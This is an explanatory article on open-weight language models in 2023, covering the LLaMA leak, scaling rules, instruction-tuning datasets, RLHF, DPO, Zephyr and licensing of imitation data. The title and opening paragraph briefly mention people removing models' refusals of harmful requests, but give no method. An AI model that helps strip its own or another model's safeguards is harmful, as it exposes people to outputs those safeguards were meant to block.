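# Open-weight language models in 2023: instruction tuning, removal of refusals, and running on modest hardware

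## How capable base models became available in 2023

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use closed models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, only through their owners' services. At the start of 2023 the strongest models were closed. In March the weights of LLaMA, a family of models from Facebook's owner Meta, leaked online, and in the following months several companies released models of similar or better quality under licences that allowed commercial use. Volunteers, academics and small firms trained these models to follow instructions. Some also removed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, and others made the models run on laptops and phones.

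Few of those people could have trained the underlying models. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper describing the models, estimates that Meta's developers used 2,048 high-end graphics processors for about five months. Anyone with a copy of the weights had the result of that work without paying for it.

### What a base model is

The LLaMA models were base models, which means that Meta had trained them only to predict the next token of a text. Models read and produce text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was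 one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then repeats the process with more text. Meta trained the smallest LLaMA model on a trillion tokens.

Training a base model to predict the next token requires no human labeling, because the text already contains the correct answers. A model that reliably predicts the end of a sentence about the boiling point of water needs weights that encode something about water, and language models acquire much of what looks like knowledge in this way.

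To generate text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A base model therefore continues a document rather than answering a person. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", it may produce "Paris" or four more quiz questions, since such lines often appear in lists. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which resumes training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Because the weights already carry general knowledge, fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computation that the original training did.

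### What a person can do with the weights

OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT only through a web page and a programming interface. The Decoder pointed out that this let the company control how people used the models and filter out violent or sexual content. The owner of such a service sees every request and can block users, suddenly change the model, or withdraw it. Some owners also sell fine-tuning, but they decide which models customers may tune and can screen the training data.

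Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on a machine with no internet connection. The smallest LLaMA model has 6.7 billion parameters, which take up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. The holder can record what happens inside the model as it processes a sentence, retrain it on any text, compress it, and pass the altered copy on. Fortune (2023) described the leaked LLaMA as something anyone could download, tamper with and deploy however they liked. Researchers had good reasons to want this kind of access. Joelle Pineau of Meta told IEEE Spectrum that she expected researchers to build applications on a released model with modest computing budgets, and also to "pull it apart" in search of flaws. The same access allows both research and tampering, and the developer cannot recall a copy once it has been distributed.

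"Open-weight" means only that people can get the file containing a model's weights, not that they may lawfully use it however they like. "Open source" is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for open-source software, adopted a definition for AI in October 2024. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the developer must publish the code and a detailed account of the training data. Many models that their developers advertise as open source do not meet that definition. A research-only licence permits study and forbids commercial use, whether or not the developer also checks who is asking for the file.

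### The release and leak of LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, named for their billions of parameters, or weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that smaller models would let researchers without large computing facilities study models of this kind. The company published the code for running the models but put the weights under a noncommercial research licence. It would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. The public could not download the weights, so LLaMA was not yet an open-weight model.

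The restriction lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets many computers share files directly with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, noted that the post covered the entire package, not just the smallest model. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* judged LLaMA the most powerful model of its kind yet available to the public.

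Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meanwhile, Meta tried to have copies removed. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a staff member at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, told the owner of one page that Meta had asked for its removal as an unauthorised distribution, and invited both sides to explain their positions publicly. Meta then filed a copyright complaint with the code-hosting site GitHub on 20 March against a repository with a script that downloaded the weights from a mirror. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) alleged that all or most of the repository's copies infringed to the same extent, and GitHub applied the notice to the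 whole network of 403 repositories.

These measures made the weights harder to find on respectable websites but could not remove the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded. By the time of the GitHub complaint, programmers were running the smaller models on laptops with a program called llama.cpp, and a Stanford group had fine-tuned the 7B model to follow instructions, producing Alpaca. In June, two US senators sent Meta a letter asking how it had assessed the risk of such a leak. Senator Josh Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

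### Why a small model was worth having

A leak of weights in 2020 would have been much less useful to people with ordinary computers, because models good enough to be interesting were too large to run on them. OpenAI's GPT-3, from that year, has 175 billion parameters. That changed with a finding about how developers should divide a training budget between model size and the amount of training text.

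The prevailing advice had been to spend most of any extra computing power on model size. With ten times the budget, a developer was supposed to make the model 5.5 times larger and increase the training text only 1.8 times. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested this advice with more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. In one set of runs, they fixed nine computing budgets, trained models of different sizes at each, and gave every model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models had too few parameters to make full use of their tokens, and larger models used up the budget before they had trained on enough tokens. As budgets grew, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens increased in about equal proportion. Their estimates pair 1 billion parameters with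 20.2 billion tokens and 10 billion parameters with 205 billion tokens, which led to the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule directly by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. As the rule predicted, Chinchilla did better. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. GPT-3 had been trained on far too little text for its size, with fewer than two tokens per parameter.

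Training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data. Running the finished model takes about 2 per parameter for each token it processes, because every weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes three times as many because the program must also work out how to adjust each weight. The following estimates apply these approximations to the model sizes and token counts that Touvron and colleagues report.

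| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Training cost (10²² operations) | Running cost per token (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 31.5 | 350 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1,000 | 149 | 4.0 | 13 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1,000 | 77 | 7.8 | 26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1,400 | 43 | 27 | 65 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1,400 | 21 | 55 | 130 |

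The largest LLaMA model was trained on almost exactly as much text as the 20-token rule prescribes, and the smallest on more than seven times the amount prescribed for its size. To get the lowest loss from the compute used to train LLaMA-7B, Meta would, under the rule, have trained a model of about 18 billion parameters on about 370 billion tokens. That model would have needed 2.7 times as much computation and memory as LLaMA-7B whenever anyone ran it.

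Touvron and colleagues deliberately chose the smaller model. They argued that the Chinchilla rule minimises training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model, which comes to dominate once many people use it. They also found that a 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) later calculated when training a smaller model on more text reduces total compute. In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a 13B model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7B model can reach that quality if it trains on more text, and total compute falls by 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17%. The smaller model saves 2 × 6 billion operations per token, or 2.4 × 10²² over 2 trillion tokens. Since the net saving is 1.7 × 10²², the additional training must take about 0.7 × 10²² operations,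 which the smaller model saves back after processing some 600 billion tokens. Chinchilla's proportions remain the better choice for a model that only its developer's own staff will try out.

Hobbyists had even more reason to prefer small models trained for longer. They had not paid for the training, so only the running cost and memory mattered to them. From their point of view, extra training was worthwhile as long as the model kept improving.

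It does keep getting better, though more and more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the price of having a limited number of parameters, and the third the price of having seen a limited amount of text. More text can make up for a smaller model because the two shortfalls simply add. Doubling the text, however, cuts the third term by only 18% and leaves the second where it was. For a model of LLaMA-7B's size and training the two terms come out at a little under 0.2 each, so even unlimited text would remove only about half of the avoidable loss. These are rough figures, since Meta used different data from the data behind the formula.

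Sardana and colleagues tested how far extra text helps by training 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling up to the highest ratio, though they trained only their smallest model that far and took the larger ones no higher than 1,000. They also found that a formula fitted on ordinary ratios overestimates how much additional text helps in long training runs. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original analysis, cites later work that found a lower optimal ratio for higher-quality data.

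Developers have since trained models on many more tokens per parameter than LLaMA. Meta trained the 8B version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes deliberate overtraining as a common choice for models that will serve many requests.

### How LLaMA-13B compared with GPT-3

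Meta's most quoted result was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. By the approximations above, LLaMA-13B required a quarter as much computation as GPT-3 to train and less than a thirteenth as much to run. It fitted on a single data-centre graphics processor.

LLaMA-13B seems to have been about as good as GPT-3 overall and clearly better on some benchmarks. It scored 78.1 to GPT-3's 60.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 74.8 to 68.8 on the easier set of ARC science questions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a scene, it led by only 79.2 to 78.9. GPT-3 was ahead by 81.0 to 80.1 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and by 57.6 to 56.4 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Touvron and colleagues took GPT-3's scores from earlier papers rather than rerunning the model, so differences of about a point are weak evidence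 that either model was better.

The models that leaked in March 2023 were a good deal weaker than the best closed models, but they were far better than anything that had previously run on a single processor, and people could go on improving them. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25 and human experts average about 90, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9 and GPT-3, by then nearly three years old, scored 43.9. LLaMA-65B reached 63.4, a few points behind Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, neither of which the public could download. Touvron and colleagues put the state of the art at 77.4, for OpenAI's code-davinci-002.

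### From leaked weights to licensed ones

The leaked files were nearly useless to companies, which had no legal right to them. Even researchers whom Meta had approved were not allowed to sell what they built with LLaMA. People who fine-tuned the model had trouble publishing the result, because their altered weights still contained Meta's. Several groups released only the numerical difference between their weights and the originals, which users had to add to a copy of LLaMA obtained elsewhere.

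Other developers removed that obstacle within months. The American company MosaicML trained MPT-7B, a model nearly the same size as LLaMA-7B, on the same number of tokens. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B. Meta then released Llama 2, and the French start-up Mistral AI had released two models by the end of the year.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Licence |
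|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | May 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | Apache 2.0, after a few days under a licence with royalties |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta's own; commercial use with conditions |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | not disclosed | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion, of which 12.9 billion work on each token | not disclosed | Apache 2.0 |

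Mixtral has two figures because it uses a different design, the mixture of experts. Each layer has eight smaller blocks of weights, called experts, instead of one large block, and a small router picks two of them for each token. The computation per token depends on the weights in use, so Mixtral needs about as much as LLaMA-13B. However, all the experts must still be held in memory, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, so the model runs efficiently on a large machine but is awkward to run on a small one.

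Apache 2.0 is an ordinary open-source software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the material for any purpose if they keep the notices. Meta's licence for Llama 2 was more restrictive. It prohibited certain uses, barred developers from using the model's output to improve other language models, and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate agreement. Because of these restrictions, the Open Source Initiative disputed Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source. Meta continued to use licences of this type through Llama 4 in April 2025.

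Either kind of licence let people work with these models openly. A start-up could build a product on one, and a cloud company could offer it to customers. Anyone who had fine-tuned a model could upload the complete altered weights to Hugging Face under their own name, for others to download and develop further. The prohibited uses in Meta's licence gave the company grounds to object to some of those copies, but there was no technical barrier to training a downloaded model to do things that the licence forbade.

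## Teaching a base model to follow instructions

The base model GPT-3 was poor at following plain requests. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 119 language tasks, each with a written definition but no worked examples. It usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and continued after the answer should have ended. Its output was scored from 0 to 100 by how much of a reference answer's wording appeared in the same order. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before fine-tuning on requests paired with answers and 39.9 afterward.

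This kind of fine-tuning is called instruction tuning. The GPT-3 experiment used about 82,000 short examples, or roughly 3.5 million words, while the model's original training covered 300 billion tokens. So little text cannot have added much knowledge. Its main effect was to make the model most likely to continue a request by answering it and then stopping.

### The loss, with a worked example

A training example consists of a request x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. The training program feeds both to the model and reads off the probability that the model gave to each answer token, given the request and the part of the answer that came before. The loss is

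loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

This is the penalty used to train the base model, except that the sum leaves out the request's tokens, since a chatbot doesn't need to predict what its user will ask. Those tokens still affect every probability in the formula, because the model reads them before it reaches the answer. Wang and colleagues set their weight to zero. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes the same choice for longer conversations, where the loss includes all of the chatbot's replies but excludes the user's messages.

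Suppose the request is "Translate 'good morning' into Spanish" and the answer is "Buenos días." The answer might have four tokens, the last being a special end-of-text marker. The probabilities below are invented but follow the expected pattern.

| Answer token | Probability before tuning | Loss before | Probability after tuning | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
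| días | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end marker | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole answer | 0.0009 | 7.01 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Nearly 90% of the initial loss comes from the first token and the end marker. The base model already gives "días" a high probability after "Buenos", because the phrase is common in its training text. It gives a low probability to starting a translation, since the line could just as well come from a list of exercises, and a very low probability to stopping after two words. Training raises both probabilities. When the finished model produces the end marker, the program that runs it stops generating text, so the user sees a short answer instead of a page of Spanish exercises.

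### From 175 examples to 52,000

The loss is simple to compute, but someone has to supply the pairs of instructions and answers. OpenAI had hired annotators to write them, which took a great deal of time and money. Wang and colleagues had a language model write most of theirs.

Self-Instruct started with 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates, each with one instruction and one example. In each round, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two by GPT-3, and listed them. GPT-3 then continued the list with new instructions. The method relied on a base model's tendency to continue documents, which is a nuisance in a chatbot.

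GPT-3 also had to write an example for each new instruction. It usually wrote an input and then the answer, but that order worked badly for classification tasks, which have only a few possible answers. Given the task of detecting grammatical errors, for instance, the model mostly wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every example had the same answer. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore had the model pick an answer first and then write an input to match.

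A filter then removed much of the poor material. It rejected any new instruction whose wording overlapped with one already in the pool by 0.7 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, along with instructions about images or graphs, which a text model could not handle. It also discarded duplicate examples, examples with the same input but different answers, and answers that only repeated the input. Whatever passed went into the pool for later rounds.

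The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, many of them wrong. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable, and 54% of the examples had no faults. GPT-3 still improved substantially, which suggests that the examples were useful largely for their form.

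*Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford, kept the 175 seed tasks and simplified the rest of the procedure. More importantly, it replaced the base GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. Wang and colleagues had tuned GPT-3 on its own writing, whereas the Stanford group tuned a much smaller model on the writing of a stronger one, which made their dataset imitation data. The 52,000 instructions with answers cost less than $500, or under a cent per pair.

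They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on these pairs. This took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and cost less than $100 at most cloud providers' prices. The original training of LLaMA-7B took 82,000 processor-hours, according to LMSYS, so Alpaca's 24 processor-hours added 0.03%.

Alpaca also imitated the short answers of text-davinci-003, so its own were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. Taori and colleagues reported that it still made factual errors after tuning, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, a status the city lost in 1974.

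### Other sources of answers

Taori and colleagues published their data and code, and within weeks other groups were modifying the training method. Most kept the same loss function and changed the training examples.

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS, a group of students and professors from Berkeley and several other universities, collected about 70,000 of them. Real users had written the requests, and many conversations had several turns, whereas Alpaca's pairs were all single exchanges. The group filtered out some poor or inappropriate samples, cut long conversations into segments, and raised the maximum length of a training text from 512 tokens to 2,048. Training cost about $140 for the 7B model and $300 for the 13B model, using spare cloud capacity that the provider could take back at any moment. LMSYS estimated that it would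 otherwise have cost about $500 and $1,000.

*WizardLM* (2023) argued that existing instructions were too easy. Human annotators tire and few are experts, and the requests on ShareGPT tended to be simple. The project therefore used ChatGPT to rewrite Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds. For each rewrite, a program chose at random among six kinds. Five revised the instruction by adding a constraint, probing the subject more deeply, making a general request more specific, requiring more steps of reasoning or complicating the input. The sixth replaced the instruction with a new and rarer one from the same field.

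Each rewrite made an instruction only slightly harder, adding no more than 10 to 20 words, because a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would have made the trained model worse at ordinary ones. If a rewrite failed, for example because it added nothing or copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, the old instruction was used for another attempt. The procedure took 624,000 calls to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 instructions. WizardLM's developers trained on only 70,000 of them, to compare their data with an equal amount of Vicuna's.

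Microsoft's Orca, also from 2023, changed the answers instead. Its developers had GPT-4 and ChatGPT explain their reasoning step by step, and trained a LLaMA model on the explanations. This might help because the loss is computed on each token of the answer. If the answer to a sum is just "12", the model gets a correction on one or two tokens and has to produce the result without intermediate steps. A worked solution gives it corrections on perhaps a hundred tokens, and each step makes the next one easier to predict.

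Databricks, a data-software company, had its own staff write the answers, but its first model, Dolly, used Alpaca's data to tune GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. The software developer Willison wrote in *Hello Dolly* (2023) that tuning turned a raw model that was extremely hard to interact with into something that felt much more like ChatGPT. Instruction tuning therefore did not require LLaMA, or even a recent base model. Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023) put the cost of training at less than $30.

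More than 5,000 Databricks employees wrote 15,000 instruction-and-response pairs for Dolly 2.0 during March and April 2023. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) describes how the company turned the work into a game, with incentives for employees to submit examples and improve their colleagues' examples. The tasks included brainstorming, summarising and extracting information from a passage. Databricks tuned a 12-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI's Pythia family and published the data, code and weights for commercial use.

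OpenAssistant, which the German non-profit LAION began in 2022, relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reported contributions from more than 13,500 people in 35 languages. Volunteers could contribute single messages instead of whole conversations, so the project lost at most one message if someone quit partway. One person wrote an opening request, others wrote competing replies, and others ranked the replies or continued from one of them, so that each conversation grew into a tree.

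Volunteers wrote so many opening requests that the website held a lottery to choose which ones to continue, although many said they most enjoyed writing the assistant's replies. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the dataset, 52,159 consisted of an opening request still waiting for its first reply, and 10,968 were complete. To encourage replies, which were harder to write, the website awarded more points for them than for requests, and withheld many of those points until other users had judged the reply. It also ranked users by complaints and negative labels on a "Trollboard", to show moderators whom to check. Volunteers produced 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. Most messages were in English or Spanish, and a small number of contributors wrote a large share of them. The 270 people who answered a survey were overwhelmingly male.

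| Model or dataset | Base model | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the answers | Size | Reported training cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA-7B | text-davinci-003, from 175 human seeds | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 pairs | Under $100; 3 hours on 8 A100s |
| Vicuna | LLaMA-7B and 13B | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | 70,000 conversations | $140 and $300 |
| WizardLM | LLaMA-7B | ChatGPT, from Alpaca's instructions | ChatGPT | 70,000 pairs, from 250,000 | 70 hours on 8 V100s |
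| Dolly 2.0 | Pythia, 12B | Employees | Employees | 15,000 pairs | Not given |
| OpenAssistant | Several | Volunteers | Volunteers | 161,443 messages | Not given |
| LIMA | LLaMA-65B | Mostly forum and website users, and the researchers | The same | 1,000 pairs | Not given |

### LIMA and the case for a thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that most of these datasets were far larger than necessary. According to its "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and tuning teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use when responding to people. If so, a small number of consistent examples ought to be enough.

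The researchers assembled 1,000 examples, each a request paired with an answer. They took 400 highly rated questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, 200 examples from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The requests covered many subjects, but the answers all had roughly the same tone. Automatic filters removed, for example, Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. The set contained about 750,000 tokens, less than a millionth of LLaMA-65B's original training data.

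To test whether more data helps, Zhou and colleagues also tuned LLaMA-65B on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. Crowd workers compared the two models' answers to 300 requests and tended to prefer LIMA's. This is good evidence that a thousand carefully chosen examples can beat fifty times as many cheaply produced ones. But the datasets differed in both size and quality, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

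Further experiments on LLaMA-7B compared training sets, with ChatGPT marking the answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples in each case, filtering for quality and style raised the average mark by half a point. Stack Exchange examples also worked better than the same number from wikiHow, where nearly every request begins with "How to". Adding more examples of the same kind brought little or no improvement. LIMA could hold a coherent conversation even though its 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and it became much better at this after the researchers added 30. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so the ability must already have been present in some form.

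*LIMA*'s evidence comes mostly from general requests and people's preferences between answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested tasks with right answers. It compared Llama 3 8B tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. The task-specific examples gave far better results on their own tasks.

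That result weakens the practical version of the claim more than the theoretical one. Someone who wants a model to solve mathematics problems should not expect to get there by training it on a thousand answers about cooking and travel. But a thousand worked problems are also too few to teach a model arithmetic, so some of the gain may have come from learning to write out intermediate steps, which Zhou and colleagues could reasonably call a format. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the work that followed and concludes that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens. It makes an exception for reasoning, which its experiments suggest is less superficial.

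### Training on comparisons

Instruction tuning alone trains a model on answers to imitate, with no examples marked as plausible but worse. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled. These labels are often easier to get than good answers, because a person who couldn't write a good summary can still say which of two is clearer.

OpenAI and other large developers used these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. It starts from an instruction-tuned model and trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference in scores:

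p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. The program also subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model's output diverges from that of the instruction-tuned model. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing kinds of text that the reward model was never trained to score, or converge on a single high-scoring answer.

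This procedure was awkward for small teams because it requires several large models at once, generates text throughout training, and is often unstable. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a bad one can greatly harm the final result.

In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. Write p_ref for the probabilities of the instruction-tuned model, which serves as a fixed reference, and β for the strength of the penalty on drifting away from it. For any scoring rule r, the model that gets the best balance of score and penalty is

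p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In other words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it exactly is hopeless. But the equation can be solved for the score instead:

r(x, y) = β ln [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

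The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same request. Both scores contain the same Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a formula in which the language model's own probabilities play the part of the score. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ( β ln [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

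The first term inside the brackets measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same thing for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first term increases relative to the second. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

β determines how far the model must move to satisfy the labels. At 0.1, a common value, the gap between the two logarithms has to reach about 22 before the formula gives the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning. That corresponds to a ratio in the billions, which sounds extreme. For answers of 200 tokens, however, it takes only an average change of between 5% and 6% in the probability of each token, upwards in one answer and downwards in the other. A larger β would make a smaller change sufficient and keep the model closer to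 the reference.

The size of each correction depends on how badly the model ranks the pair. The correction has a weight of 0.1 if the formula gives the preferred answer a 90% chance, and 0.9 if it gives that answer a 10% chance. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected answer becomes less likely still. DPO also learns from a fixed collection of pairs, so it never tests the new answers the model would write as it changes. Small teams accepted these limits because the training was about as simple as instruction tuning. Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO only on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which was close to the size most of the community used.

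### How Zephyr-7B put the pieces together

The best-known early example is *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which came from Hugging Face in October. It started from Mistral 7B and used no human annotation.

For instruction tuning they used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. They first trained on all of it, and the resulting model got capital letters wrong and began its answer to "How do I clean my car?" by explaining that it had no personal experiences. They then corrected the capitalization in the dialogues and filtered them down to about 200,000.

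The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 requests, each with answers from four models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues labelled the highest-rated answer as preferred and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always picking the worst would have made the comparisons too easy and too uniform. They then ran DPO with the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s.

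They also left out parts of the process to see which ones mattered, and measured the results on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 |
| Instruction tuning only | 6.64 |
| Instruction tuning, then more of it on the highest-rated answers | 6.19 |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO | 7.00 |

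DPO could not replace instruction tuning. The model trained without instruction tuning could give a correct answer and then keep producing strings of the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, failing to stop much as a base model does. The model in the third row was trained on the best UltraFeedback answers without the rejected ones, and its score went down. The improvement from DPO therefore seems to have come from the contrast between good and less good answers, not simply from exposure to better ones.

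The released model had three rounds of DPO instead of one and scored 7.34. By then it ranked every pair in its training data correctly. That normally suggests a model has memorised its examples, but its conversation scores kept rising. Those scores deserve some caution because GPT-4 both assigned them and supplied the ratings used in training. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 favours models trained on its output. They measured only helpfulness and left safety to later work.

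### OpenAI's terms and imitation data

Alpaca, Vicuna, WizardLM, Orca and Zephyr all depended on output from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use it this way. Its consumer terms prohibit using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", as well as extracting output automatically. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) contain a similar ban with some exceptions.

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because of OpenAI's clause, though LLaMA's licence would have ruled out commercial use anyway. Databricks avoided that licence by using GPT-J, but OpenAI's clause was still an obstacle to commercial use because Dolly was trained on Alpaca's data. When customers asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, the company replied in writing "probably not". Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the answer was "unfortunately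 'no.'" To allow commercial use, Databricks trained Dolly 2.0 on a dataset written by its employees.

The clause is part of a contract between OpenAI and its users, so it does not by itself settle what happens when one person generates a dataset and a stranger downloads it. Vicuna was an even less direct case, since ChatGPT's users had produced the conversations and LMSYS collected them from another website. LMSYS nevertheless listed OpenAI's terms among the conditions on its demonstration, limited the demonstration to non-commercial use, and kept the dataset private. The word "compete" is also vague, since a hobbyist's chatbot competes with OpenAI in a very different way from a rival company's product.

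Changing the base model does not remove the restrictions on training data. Mistral 7B has an Apache 2.0 licence, but the dialogues and ratings used to train Zephyr, which is based on it, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Using an open-weight model to write the answers may not help either, because Meta's licence for Llama 2, like OpenAI's terms, restricted using its output to train other models. Answers written by people avoid both restrictions, but writing them takes thousands of people's time.

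The rule has outlasted the models that made it an issue. According to ConductAtlas' independent summary, *OpenAI Terms of Use*, the current consumer terms date from 1 January 2026 and include the ban. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* for business customers also includes it, "except for a Permitted Exception".

### Open post-training in 2025 and 2026

Developers now call everything done to a model after its original training "post-training". The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has published some of the most complete open recipes for it, including Tulu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025. Both begin with instruction tuning followed by DPO, as Zephyr did. They then add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so no person or language model has to judge it. The model attempts a problem, the program compares its final answer with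 the known solution, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

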